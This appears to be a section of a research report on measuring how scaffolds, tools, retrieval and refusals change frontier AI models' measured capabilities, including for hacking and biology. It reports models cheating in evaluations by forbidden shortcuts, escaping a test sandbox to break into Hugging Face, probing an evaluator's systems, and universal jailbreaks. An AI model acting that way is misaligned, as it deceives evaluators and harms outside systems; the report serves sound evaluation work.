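Time and information complement each other, whereas search and compiler feedback were substitutes. Adding the separate gains from substitutes overestimates their combined effect, which is the safer mistake for an evaluator who wants a cautious estimate. The sum is too low when options are complements, as in the invented example of tools and retrieval. A well-informed attacker could also gain from extra time that had seemed useless in tests of a poorly informed agent.

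The ranking of the options wasn't the same for every model either. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect and information mattered less. With Step-3.7-Flash, an open model from another company, information still had the largest effect.

How evaluators define an option can matter as much as whether they include it. Of the five options, instructing the agent to check its work had the smallest effect on its score. When Wiedmann and colleagues instead gave two of the models a tool that scored a draft answer against the correct solution, both did better on every task. This is an unusually strong check that most attackers wouldn't have, but an evaluator who had tried only the instruction might have concluded that checking doesn't help.

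### Interactions with the task

An option's effect can also depend on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes a way to measure this, called generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores into main effects and interactions. If all the agents face the same tasks, a task that suits one agent and not another affects their ranking, while a task that is hard for everyone doesn't.

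According to Liu and Han, Srinivasan (2026) used this method and found that differences in agents' average performance explained less than 3% of the variance in outcomes, while the interaction between agent and task explained 7–23%. In the earlier example, configurations A and B both averaged 55% over two tasks, so the choice between them has no main effect but makes a large difference on each task.

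The choice of agent may still matter despite the 3% figure. Much of the variance in single outcomes usually comes from differences in task difficulty and from chance, and agents of similar strength will have a small main effect in any study. But if agent-by-task effects are larger than average differences between agents, a formula fitted to average scores will often pick the wrong configuration for a particular task. To predict what someone with a single goal could achieve, evaluators would need to fit the formula to a narrow family of tasks.

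### From three options to dozens

Formulas with terms for single options and pairs of options seem adequate when a few tools or instructions do overlapping jobs and are tested on one model and one kind of task. The Lean experiment is the best example. The agent in that experiment did about as well with the best single option as with every option switched on, so evaluators may not need the formula in such cases.

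Every option set tested here needs a formula with pair terms, except perhaps the two instructions with Flash-Lite. Evaluators should measure interactions on the frozen model itself rather than carry pair terms over from another model. They should also not assume that a scaffold or a time limit will have the same effect on both models.

We can infer little from these experiments about what happens with twenty or more options. Three yes/no options form one triple, but twenty form 1,140. Suppose the interaction within each triple added just 0.05 points to the score, far too little for any of these studies to detect. With ten options on, the 120 triples would add 6 points, and with all twenty on, the 1,140 triples would add 57. Real three-way interactions would presumably not all push the score in the same direction, but a small three-way term in one experiment is no evidence that their total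 is small.

These experiments also tested only options that the researchers expected to matter, and such expectations can be wrong. Starace predicted that planner-then-executor would do best on questions with attached documents. It didn't, though only 16 questions had suitable attachments. Rare combinations that succeed only when many settings are right would be even harder to predict, and testing two or three options can't reveal them.

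A cheap check would at least show whether interactions are large. An evaluator can switch each option on by itself, starting from the baseline, and then switch each one off by itself, starting from the full configuration. If the effects simply add up, the two measurements will agree. In the Lean data they do not:

| Tool | Gain when added to nothing | Loss when removed from the full set |
|---|---|---|
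| Compiler feedback | 41.5 | 24.5 |
| Search | 13.25 | 1.75 |
| Translator | 4.75 | −1.5 |

For twenty options, this check takes 42 configurations, including the baseline and the full set. With 40 tasks at $10 an attempt, it would cost $16,800, a fifth of the price of measuring enough configurations to estimate the interaction between every pair. The evaluator would learn which options depend on the rest, but not which specific options they interact with. With a single attempt at each task, the margin of error on each difference would be about 20 points, so the evaluator would find only large interactions without paying for more runs.

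## Does a better scaffold add abilities or reliability?

A scaffold can raise an agent's average score by helping it solve new tasks or succeed more often on tasks it already solved sometimes. Most of the scores compared so far are averages over single attempts, which can't separate these two effects. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measured them separately. Coverage here means the share of tasks a model solves at least once in many attempts, and reliability means how often it succeeds on the tasks it can solve.

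Suppose a better scaffold raises the success rate on one task from 2% to 40%. A person with a single attempt becomes 20 times as likely to succeed. But an attacker who can make 200 attempts and recognise a success already had a 98% chance of succeeding at least once with the old scaffold. If better scaffolds only added reliability, an evaluator could estimate what a patient attacker might achieve by running a simple scaffold many times. If they also add abilities, those runs will miss tasks that another scaffold would make routine.

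### Sixty-four attempts at each question

Kim and colleagues started with simple scaffolds for frozen models and used an automated search to improve them. Claude Opus 5 wrote up to 40 candidate scaffolds per search. The researchers then ran the original and improved scaffolds 64 or 128 times on every test task and calculated pass@k. For comparison, they also ran the original scaffold with a larger model from the same family, or with the same model at a higher reasoning effort.

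One of the benchmarks was LawBench, where the model reads a description of a case and predicts the criminal charges.

| Model and scaffold | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 18.9% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, improved | 44.0% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, original | 28.0% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, improved | 38.7% | 59% |

With one attempt per question, the small model in the improved scaffold beat the large model in its original scaffold by 16 points. The lead disappeared at 11 attempts, and at 64 the small model was 4 points behind. About 21 of the 25 points that the small model gained at one attempt came from 49 questions it had also solved at least once with the original scaffold. It solved seven questions that it had never solved with the original scaffold, and failed four that it had. The test had only 100 questions, so the 4-point deficit is much less certain than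 the 16-point lead. But the large model showed the same pattern with its own improved scaffold, gaining almost 11 points at one attempt and solving one fewer question at 64.

Coverage is a poor measure of ability when a model can succeed by guessing. Another of the benchmarks, Symptom2Disease, has 22 possible diagnoses. Picking one at random 64 times would produce the right one at least once on 95% of questions, and GPT-OSS-20B covered 95–96% with either scaffold. Kim and colleagues showed that both scaffolds did far better than guessing at four and eight attempts, but coverage at 64 attempts is almost no evidence of ability. LawBench answers are harder to guess because each is a set of charges.

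### Hard questions and simulated apps

Two of the other benchmarks let the scaffold gather information as it works. HotpotQA questions require facts from two documents, and AppWorld agents write code to operate simulated apps. Across all tasks, the improved scaffolds performed nearly as well as the larger model or higher effort setting, even at 128 attempts.

On hard HotpotQA questions, by contrast, better scaffolds raised coverage little or not at all. Qwen3-8B covered 70.7% with its original scaffold and 70.7–73.2% with two improved ones, while the larger Qwen3-32B covered 78.0%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 questions, which would make the gaps only one to three questions. The pattern is more convincing because it held when Kim and colleagues repeated the search with more hard questions among the tasks it learned from. The success rate on hard questions at one attempt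 rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model, but coverage stayed at 73.2%. They also examined all 40 candidates from one search, and none beat the larger model on hard questions at any number of attempts.

On hard AppWorld tasks, one improved scaffold raised coverage from 82.5% to 88.9%, and another raised it to 92.1%. The high effort setting, which adds reasoning, also reached 92.1%. Here the better scaffolds let the model solve new tasks, but no more of them than extra reasoning did.

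An improved scaffold can also reduce coverage. When Kim and colleagues moved the text-classification scaffold to three new datasets, it covered 6 to 11 points less than the original scaffold at 64 attempts. One of these datasets requires exactly one label for each bank customer's question, but the improved scaffold used a prompt that allowed several, which had suited LawBench.

### Why retrieval and tools can widen coverage

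One HotpotQA question depends on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold used the question as its second search query, and in 128 runs it never retrieved the article on the producer, George Litto. The improved scaffold searched for the name it had just found. It retrieved the article in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122.

Rewording a prompt changes how likely the model is to produce an answer, but the answer still has to come from its weights or the text it is given. A search can add missing information to that text. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for the nationality of a film's director. The agent needs the director's name from the first search before it can write the second query. If it is limited to one search per attempt, it can't make up for the missing second search by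 trying again, unless it remembers or guesses the answer.

Zhai and colleagues extend pass@k to pass@(k, T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may take up to T rounds of interaction. A scaffold can raise k by repeating attempts and T by running a longer agent loop. The measure also applies to a fixed model, but their results don't, because they retrained the model in their experiments.

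Feedback from running code can have the same effect as a search, because an agent that sees an error message can fix a mistake it would otherwise repeat. A prompt can also widen coverage if it contains facts the model lacks, such as the commands for reaching each service in Li and colleagues' office-work experiment. The important factor seems to be whether a change gives the model new information, which rewording alone does not do.

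A small study of chip verification offers similar evidence. In *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026), Kimi K3 solved 5 of 12 tasks at least once in five attempts with the old scaffold, and 9 with one found by automated search. It solved five tasks that it had not solved before and failed one that it had. Five attempts per task are too few to show that the new scaffold added abilities, since a model that solves a task one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing all five. With the old scaffold, Kimi K3 also reached a final answer in only 34 of 60 attempts, against 58 with the new one.

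Comparing many scaffolds can exaggerate how many more tasks they enable a model to solve. In *HELIX*, Fan and Huang (2026) built 64 variants of the coding agent Pi by mixing in parts of three other agents, then ran each once on 100 programming tasks. Pi solved 50 tasks and the best variant solved 52. Together, the 65 scaffolds solved 79 different tasks, which suggests that the variants added 29. But when Fan and Huang ran Pi alone ten times, it solved 72 tasks at least once. Rerunning Pi therefore achieved most of the apparent gain, and more reruns might have closed the remaining gap of seven tasks.

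### No successes in 128 attempts

An evaluator who sees no success in n independent attempts can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 4.6% for 64 attempts and 2.3% for 128. Rates below that can still be dangerous. If a model succeeds one time in a thousand, the evaluator has an 88% chance of seeing nothing in 128 attempts. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, which would cost $10,000 at AISI's average of $10 a run, has a 63% chance of at least one success.

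The limit also applies only to the configuration the evaluator tested. On the *Blow Out* question, 128 failures with the original scaffold would have put its success rate below 2.3%, yet the improved scaffold succeeded 95% of the time. Before treating a score of zero as evidence that a model can't do a task, an evaluator should check whether the agent ever obtained the information the task requires.

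Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition would include almost any question with a short answer, because a model that picks its words partly at random has a tiny chance of producing most short answers. A statement about coverage therefore needs to specify the number of attempts as well as the scaffold.

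### How a search writes scaffolds

People no longer have to design scaffolds by hand. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe the search method that Kim and colleagues used. The model under test stays frozen throughout, and a second model, the builder, rewrites the code around it:

1. The search program runs a few existing scaffolds on a set of search tasks. It saves their code, scores and full records of each run in a folder.
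2. The builder, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, reads what it needs from the folder and works out why earlier scaffolds failed. In the most demanding experiment it read a median of 82 files per round.
3. The builder writes one or more new scaffolds, which can change the prompts, retrieval, memory or control logic.
4. The program checks that each new scaffold runs, tests it with the frozen model and adds the results to the folder.
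5. After about 20 rounds and 60 scaffolds, the program keeps those that no other scaffold beats on every measure, such as accuracy and length of input. The researchers score these on separate test tasks.

A search takes a few hours. In a text-classification experiment, Lee and colleagues compared the search with independent rewrites of the starting scaffold, using the same number of evaluations for each. The best independent rewrite scored 44.2% on the search tasks, while the search's best scaffold scored 56.7% and its median scaffold scored 50.0%. When the builder could see code and scores but not the records of each run, its best scaffold scored 41.3%, so most of the advantage came from reading the records to see what had gone wrong.

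The independent rewrites resemble random draws from a declared distribution, so this result is direct evidence, on a harmless task, that search finds configurations that random sampling is likely to miss.

Scaffold search may have less of an advantage over repeated attempts at the task itself. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compared scaffold search with repeated attempts and with repeated revision of an answer, all on equal budgets. Scaffold search did not reliably do better, according to Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Harness-Delta Attribution*. Someone with one task and a reliable way to check answers might therefore do as well by retrying, though a scaffold can be reused across many similar tasks.

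### The builder's knowledge

Ding and colleagues examined where the gains from three search methods came from. They gave the original scaffold as much computing as each improved scaffold used, and they removed any shortcuts from the improved scaffold that worked only because of how the benchmark was made. In the 21 cases with a significant gain on the search tasks, shortcuts accounted for at least 54% of the gain on average and extra computing for 14%, leaving at most 32% for improvements that might carry over to other tasks. In software repair, however, most of the gain came from improvements that might carry over.

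In the most extreme case, the builder, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote a 503-line scaffold for a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to play a household simulation called ALFWorld. The scaffold completed every task used in the search without calling the model, so the score measured the builder's code and not the frozen model's abilities. The code contained rules for where objects are usually found and how to heat, cool or clean them. Ding and colleagues suspect that these rules drew on prior knowledge of the benchmark, because scaffolds like this also did almost perfectly on held-out games of kinds absent from the search.

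Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, studied this kind of transfer deliberately. In 72 runs, builder models wrote scaffolds to help a weaker model answer questions about what characters know, believe and want. Each builder could practise on 5% of the questions, with the answers provided. In the 57 runs with GPT-5.4-mini as the weaker model, the scaffolds raised its average accuracy from 0.488 to 0.763, and the best run reached 0.912. Much of the improvement came from code that did part of the reasoning, sent each type of question to a suitable procedure and enforced the answer format.

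Scaffolds built by GPT-5.5 raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 0.387 on average, while scaffolds GPT-5.4-mini built for itself raised it by 0.193. So GPT-5.4-mini could get about half of the larger gain without a stronger model's help.

Configuration uplift depends on who or what the evaluator allows to build the scaffold. To estimate what someone could do with the model, the evaluator should allow any builder that person could use. To describe the frozen model's own ability, it is fairer to use a scaffold that the model built for itself. The evaluator can also rerun a finished scaffold with a much weaker model. If the score barely falls, most of the ability comes from the scaffold's code.

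### Which models gain most

Qian and colleagues found smaller gains for a stronger model. Five builders wrote scaffolds for both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash. The average gain was 0.262 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.110 for Gemini, which had started at 0.761. Gemini's accuracy fell slightly on the two sets of questions it already answered best.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, which tested three small models on seven routine business tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro built the scaffolds, with a budget of $20 per search. The scaffolds significantly improved performance in 16 of the 21 pairings of task and model, and in seven the small model caught up with Gemini 3.1 Pro running in a generic scaffold.

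| Small model | Generic scaffold | Adapted scaffold | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 31.4% | 80.2% | 48.8 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 26.9% | 74.8% | 47.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.5% | 25.0% | 15.5 |

Ministral, the weakest model, gained the least and stayed at zero on two tasks. On one of those, finding anomalies in sensor data, Gemma rose from 5.0% to 99.4%. Its new scaffold had a custom database tool, a list of seven tools instead of more than 40, and an explanation of how the tables were named. From the generic scaffold scores alone, 5% and 0%, an evaluator would have had little reason to expect such different outcomes.

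*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), which tested seven models, helps reconcile the two studies. Middling models gained most from improved scaffolds. Strong models had little room to improve, and weak ones often failed to use the material the scaffolds added. Qwen3-32B loaded it only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. A weak model can still gain a lot if the scaffold's code does the work for it, as in many of Qian and colleagues' scaffolds, but it gains less if it has to follow long instructions and operate tools. Evaluators therefore can't predict a model's gain from its baseline score alone.

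### A higher score, but still a lower bound

Automated search also makes selection optimism worse, because it tries many scaffolds and keeps the one that scores best. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) asked five models to improve scaffolds for four sets of tasks. The models could see detailed results on development tasks but only an overall score on validation tasks, and they had a limited number of evaluations. Each then submitted one scaffold, which the researchers scored on hidden test tasks.

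In 115 of the 162 runs that used the validation tasks, the test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search. If the two sets were equally hard and selection had no effect, this would be expected in about half the runs, or 81. Ursekar and colleagues point out that the test tasks may simply have been harder. Either way, the final score should come from fresh tasks, as in METR's protocol.

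Even on fresh tasks from the same benchmark, a scaffold can score well by exploiting a flaw in the benchmark. In one mathematics test that Ding and colleagues used, one multiple-choice option was correct whenever it appeared. A scaffold that always picked that option correctly answered all 53 held-out questions containing it, but only 22 of the other 71. Reading the scaffold's code can reveal such a rule even when the test score doesn't.

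A search doesn't find the true maximum either, and in several of these studies a better scaffold already existed:

- Qian and colleagues' best run reached 0.912, while a scaffold designed by people scored 0.939 with the same model.
- On the GAIA benchmark, Ursekar and colleagues' most successful builder averaged 45% when it started from a scaffold that scored zero. Another scaffold they tested, with the same model, scored 59.6%.
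- Lee and colleagues' search reached 76.4% on TerminalBench-2 with Claude Opus 4.6. The leaderboard listed 81.8% for a rival, ForgeCode, though they couldn't reproduce that score from its public code.

A scaffold search gives the best score found so far, and that score can rise while the frozen model stays the same. Ursekar and colleagues tested successive Claude and GPT releases from November 2025 to July 2026 as scaffold builders, and in every series the newest release found clearly better scaffolds than the oldest. Evaluators who set a margin when a model is released have to either allow for builders that don't exist yet or repeat the search when better ones appear.

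Evaluators can usefully check expert elicitation by running a search from their own best scaffold, much like METR's proposal to have a second team try to beat the first. On GAIA, builders closed 31% of the gap to a perfect score when they started from a scaffold that scored zero, 16% from one that scored 47.5%, and 2% from one that scored 59.6%. A small gain from a strong start suggests that this builder has few easy improvements left to find, but it doesn't rule out a better scaffold of a different design.

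The $20 searches used cheap models and short tasks. With 40 tasks at $10 an attempt, testing 60 scaffolds would cost $24,000 before paying for the builder, about the same as testing 59 random configurations. An evaluator who can afford only one has to choose between the search, which will probably find a higher best score, and the random sample, which gives a percentile guarantee.

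## Do results from ordinary tasks hold for dangerous ones?

Most scaffold experiments so far have used software repair, question answering or office work. Evaluators want to know the gain for hacking, biology and similar capabilities, but few published tests compare the same model on those tasks with and without tools, retrieval or a better scaffold. For hacking, the clearest gain from a better scaffold is about as large as the one METR found on mostly ordinary tasks. The evidence for biology is too thin to support a figure.

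### One model with and without the web

The most direct comparison is in OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, from February 2025. Deep research was a model designed to browse the web and write reports. OpenAI tested it on more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string. The model was tested with and without web access, and had common hacking tools in both conditions.

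| Level of challenge | No browsing, pass@12 | Browsing, pass@12 | Browsing, pass@1 | Browsing, pass@1, without runs that found hints or solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The model scored 36 points higher with browsing on college-level challenges, but it had often found a published solution to the same challenge, as Liu and Han's coding agents did with software fixes. After OpenAI removed the runs in which the model had found hints or solutions, the pass@1 rates with and without browsing were within the margin of error of each other.

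Removing runs can introduce its own bias. If the model searched for hints mainly when it was stuck, the remaining runs are mostly on easier challenges, and the filtered scores are too high. If the published solutions were mostly for easy challenges, the remaining runs are mostly on harder ones, and the scores are too low.

In biology, browsing added only 1 to 4 points on four tests, and the 1-point gain was a single question out of 108. OpenAI says browsing helped the model find useful information for a set of unpublished virology questions, but doesn't say how many points it added.

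### A better scaffold for hacking

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two weeks of work on a scaffold for one leading model. The team changed the command-line tool, the system prompts and the way the agent handled long tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the new scaffold's success rate on hacking tasks was nearly 10 percentage points higher than that of AISI's previous best. It also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an unoptimised scaffold needed.

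METR's scaffold work in 2024 added 8 points. AISI's gain was similar, but AISI started from a scaffold it had already improved. AISI also doesn't make clear whether it measured the gain on the tasks it used for tuning. If it did, the gain could have been inflated.

In the same report, the best public scaffolds raised the success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40% compared with minimal scaffolds in late 2024, and the gap has since narrowed. The baseline was much weaker than in the hacking comparison, so this doesn't mean that coding has more room for improvement than hacking.

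SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, provides some evidence for biology in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Without OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the model scored about 54%, 60% and 68% on three tests of expert knowledge. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists SecureBio's best results in any configuration as 53.5%, 60.0% and 68.3%, so Codex can have added at most about a point to each score. This is unsurprising, because a coding scaffold is of little use for answering questions.

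None of these comparisons shows how much a specialised scaffold or a library of expert documents adds on a long biological task. To find out, evaluators would need to remove a model's refusals and test it on unpublished tasks in both a plain and an expertly built configuration, with equal budgets. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared developers' disclosures about their elicitation, and many entries read "No tests reported".

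### Reasons to expect different gains

As METR noted, easy improvements may remain on tasks that developers haven't tuned their models for. This is more likely in biology than in hacking. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington research organisation CSIS, notes that developers train models heavily on code, where success is easy to check. Hacking agents also use the same terminals and software as coding agents. Scaffold results from coding are therefore more likely to carry over to hacking than to biology, though this is an inference. Hacking results may not carry over to biology either, as the UK AI Security Institute warns about its own studies of larger budgets.

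Retrieval could matter more for dangerous tasks than for ordinary ones if the model's weights lack the necessary knowledge. OpenAI says it filters harmful material out of its training data, including content that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. A search tool might find some of what the filter removed. Browsing produced only small gains in OpenAI's biology tests, which gives little support to this idea, but those tests used the open web, and an attacker might have a specialist collection of documents.

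Physical work has the opposite effect, because it limits how much a better text answer can help. According to CSIS, people without scientific training who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether people completed a multi-step task. The limit isn't absolute, since AISI reports that novices in its own studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Still, a scaffold that raises a written score by 20 points could make much less difference in a laboratory.

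### Refusals

A model may refuse a dangerous task that it could do. Evaluators usually count this as a failure, so the model's score understates its ability. On a 60-question test of practical biology, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scores 65% if refusals and evasive answers count as wrong, and 83.8% if they count as right. Only the second score is above OpenAI's warning threshold of 80% for this test.

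The model's actual ability probably lies between the two scores. If it refused 18.8% of the questions and would have answered those as accurately as the rest, its score without refusals would be 65 / 81.2, or 80%.

SecureBio corrects for refusals by scoring models only on the questions they answer. In its April 2026 test, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on questions about human pathogens and refused almost none. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the same questions and Claude Opus 4 more than 90%, yet both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered. If refusals had counted as wrong answers, Opus 4 could have scored at most 10%. But the questions it answered may have been easier than those it refused, so the corrected scores aren't fully comparable either.

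A model can refuse a task and still help with it. In one of SecureBio's protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 declined in every run but still earned some credit, because it often offered an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria.

Refusals can also make one scaffold look better than another. Suppose a model can do half of a set of tasks with either of two scaffolds, but refuses 60% of the time with the first and 20% with the second. It will score 20% with the first and 40% with the second.

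Evaluators therefore also test versions with fewer safeguards. SecureBio tested a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with no content filters and no trained tendency to refuse. This version set a record on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, while the launch version refused the task. OpenAI's deep research model scored above 20% in every category of a test on biological threats before OpenAI added safety measures, and 0% afterwards.

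A version that doesn't refuse probably has slightly different weights, so it isn't strictly the same frozen model, but its score is a better guide to what a determined attacker could get. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around safeguards for many kinds of request, in every system it has tested. The jailbroken answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Finding a jailbreak took an expert ten minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

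### Safety scores and question format

Scaffolds can also change scores on safety benchmarks, which measure how acceptable a model's answers are. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models in four setups and analysed 60,112 responses. The benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion), and whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

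| Setup | How the model answers | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | In a single reply | 75.9% |
| ReAct | In a loop with a calculator, text search and notes | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | After a second copy criticises its draft | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | By splitting the question, answering the parts separately and combining the answers | 68.6% |

The average scores for ReAct and multi-agent were within 2 points of the direct average, but individual models varied more. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

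Much of the drop with map-reduce came from a change in question format. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and when the model split up a question, it usually left the answer options out of the parts. Gringras restored the options on 200 questions with five of the models. Across the five models combined, 85.4% of responses were safe with direct answers, 68.1% with ordinary map-reduce and 78.4% with the options restored, so restoring them recovered about 60% of the loss. It recovered 91% for Opus and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. The new prompt also told the model to consider the options, which may account for some of the improvement.

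In a separate experiment, Gringras gave models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Removing the options raised the safety score by 19.6 points on sycophancy and 4.8 on social bias, but lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, by 9.2. The two formats had different graders, so some of these changes may come from the grading.

Format affects dangerous-capability tests as well. Before OpenAI added its safety measures, deep research scored 62% on a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio. More than a year later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 55.5% on a set of 350, but it had to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, which is much harder than picking a single answer, as deep research had to.

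Gringras measured safety rather than capability, so the results provide little evidence about configuration uplift on dangerous tasks. Declining a harmful request can raise a model's safety score but lowers its score on a test of dangerous capability. A scaffold that confuses the model may lower both. The 7.3-point fall in safety with map-reduce therefore doesn't mean that the models became more dangerous, and the small average effects of the other two scaffolds don't limit how much a scaffold could help an attacker. Gringras did not test knowledge about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so the results don't show whether question format would matter there.

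### Successes gained by prohibited shortcuts

A model can also score too high by breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or explicitly forbidden. Every model AISI checked tried this in some hacking evaluations, for example by searching for solutions online or attacking a machine that wasn't the target. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

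AISI used another language model to look for cheating, and that model may have missed some. Asking the tested models about their cheating was unreliable, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI also reads the records of its published evaluations by hand, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated those results.

The treatment of shortcuts can matter more than the choice of scaffold. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

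| Runs with cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Counting the runs that used a shortcut as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without it. Discarding those runs left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. An evaluator can get a better estimate by closing the shortcut and running those tasks again.

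METR also believes that a scaffold's prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. So when a model scores higher with one scaffold than with another, the evaluator needs to check whether more cheating explains the difference.

### More access than the evaluator declared

Some shortcuts are possible because the test environment gives the model access that the evaluator didn't intend. For example, an evaluator may report a score for a model without internet access when the model had a way to reach the internet. The report then describes a different configuration from the one tested.

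CSIS describes a severe case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in a hacking evaluation used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their isolated environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained information that helped them cheat. In another case, AISI accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. It did no damage and obtained nothing.

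If a model breaks out of its test environment during a run, the result is not a valid score on the intended task. But breaking out takes hacking skill, so evaluators should record it as separate evidence of what the model can do.

Undeclared access can bias a comparison in either direction. If a model in the "no tools" condition can reach the web, the baseline is too high and the measured uplift too small. If only the condition with tools has the extra access, the uplift is too large. Evaluators therefore need to check the records from both conditions. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a tool that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation built to search its past transcripts for cheating. Evaluators could search in a similar way for connections and files that the model should not have been able to reach.

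## A worked estimate with numbers

The hypothetical evaluation below uses invented results to show how the four approaches fit together and what resources they require. Suppose evaluators want to know how well a frozen model can break into computer networks when someone else sets it up. The combined procedure is a proposal, not an established practice, because its sampling and modelling steps come from research on ordinary software.

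### The space, the baseline and the attacker

The evaluators list ten options, each on or off: a searchable collection of documents, specialist security tools, notes that survive a long session, a written plan, self-criticism by a second copy of the model, worked examples, expert advice in the prompt, helper agents, a program that checks results, and extra reasoning. None of these conflict, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 configurations. The baseline has all ten off, which leaves an agent running in a simple loop with a command line.

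The attacker is a small group with $10,000 for computing. It wants to try 1,000 targets, so it can spend $10 on each. The right measure is pass@1 because each target locks out an intruder after one failure. The evaluators price every attempt at the full $10, although some will finish sooner.

They randomly divide 420 tasks into 20 pilot tasks, 200 search tasks and 200 held-out tasks that nobody uses until the end. They publish the list of options before the first run so that they can't adjust it later to suit the results.

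### Faults and rerun noise

The baseline agent solves one of the 20 pilot tasks. The records show that the scaffold cut off long replies in nine of the failures, a fault similar to one Liu and Han found in OpenCode. After the evaluators fix this fault, as the AI Security Institute's checklist recommends, the agent solves four tasks. Without this fix, any option that shortened replies would look valuable.

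Next they run the search tasks three times with all options off and three times with all options on. The average scores are 18% and 37%. Two runs of the same configuration give different results on 16% of tasks. If the model succeeds at a task with probability p, two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so p(1 − p) averages 0.08 across tasks. The standard deviation of a score from rerunning alone is therefore √(0.08 / 200), or 2.0 points. The same calculation with the 13% that Liu and Han measured on hard coding tasks gives 1.8 points. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which would be about 2.4 points on 200.

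### Screening the options

To find out which options matter most, the evaluators test 32 configurations from a fractional factorial design. According to *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs*, the standard design of this size for ten options separates all ten main effects from the interactions between pairs, but it doesn't isolate any of the 45 pair interactions. The design's construction puts the pairs into 21 groups, one of five pairs and twenty of two, and the evaluators can estimate only the total for each group. A design with 64 configurations would isolate 33 of the pairs, and one with 128 would isolate all 45.

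Researchers have already used such designs with language models on harmless tasks. *MemTrial* (2026) tested half of the 16 combinations of four past experiences that an investment agent can draw on, and stated which effects were aliased. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 prompt components by testing 21 of 455 possible prompts, each on the same 200 mathematics problems.

The evaluators are looking only for large effects, so they run each of the 32 configurations on 40 of the search tasks. Each main effect compares 16 configurations with the other 16, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. The margin for an interaction is about 6 points. Documents add 9 points, security tools 7 and notes 4, while the other seven main effects are too small to distinguish from zero. There is also an interaction of 8 points, which could come from combining documents with tools or from combining the written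 plan with self-criticism. Documents with tools seems more likely, but this design can't separate the two.

### Fifty-nine random configurations

The evaluators then draw 59 different configurations at random and run each on all 200 search tasks, a total of 11,800 attempts. The top 5% of the space is 51 configurations, and the chance of drawing at least one of them is 95.5%. This figure excludes the 32 configurations from the screening step, because they came from a fixed recipe rather than a random draw.

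The 59 scores average 26%, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, and the best is 43%. The random draws also help resolve the interaction, because they can separate the effects of the two pairs, which the screening design couldn't. The two steps together cover about 91 configurations, which is just enough to fit a formula with a constant, ten single options and 45 pairs. In the fitted formula, most of the 8 points come from combining documents with tools, and the highest predicted score for an untested configuration is 46%.

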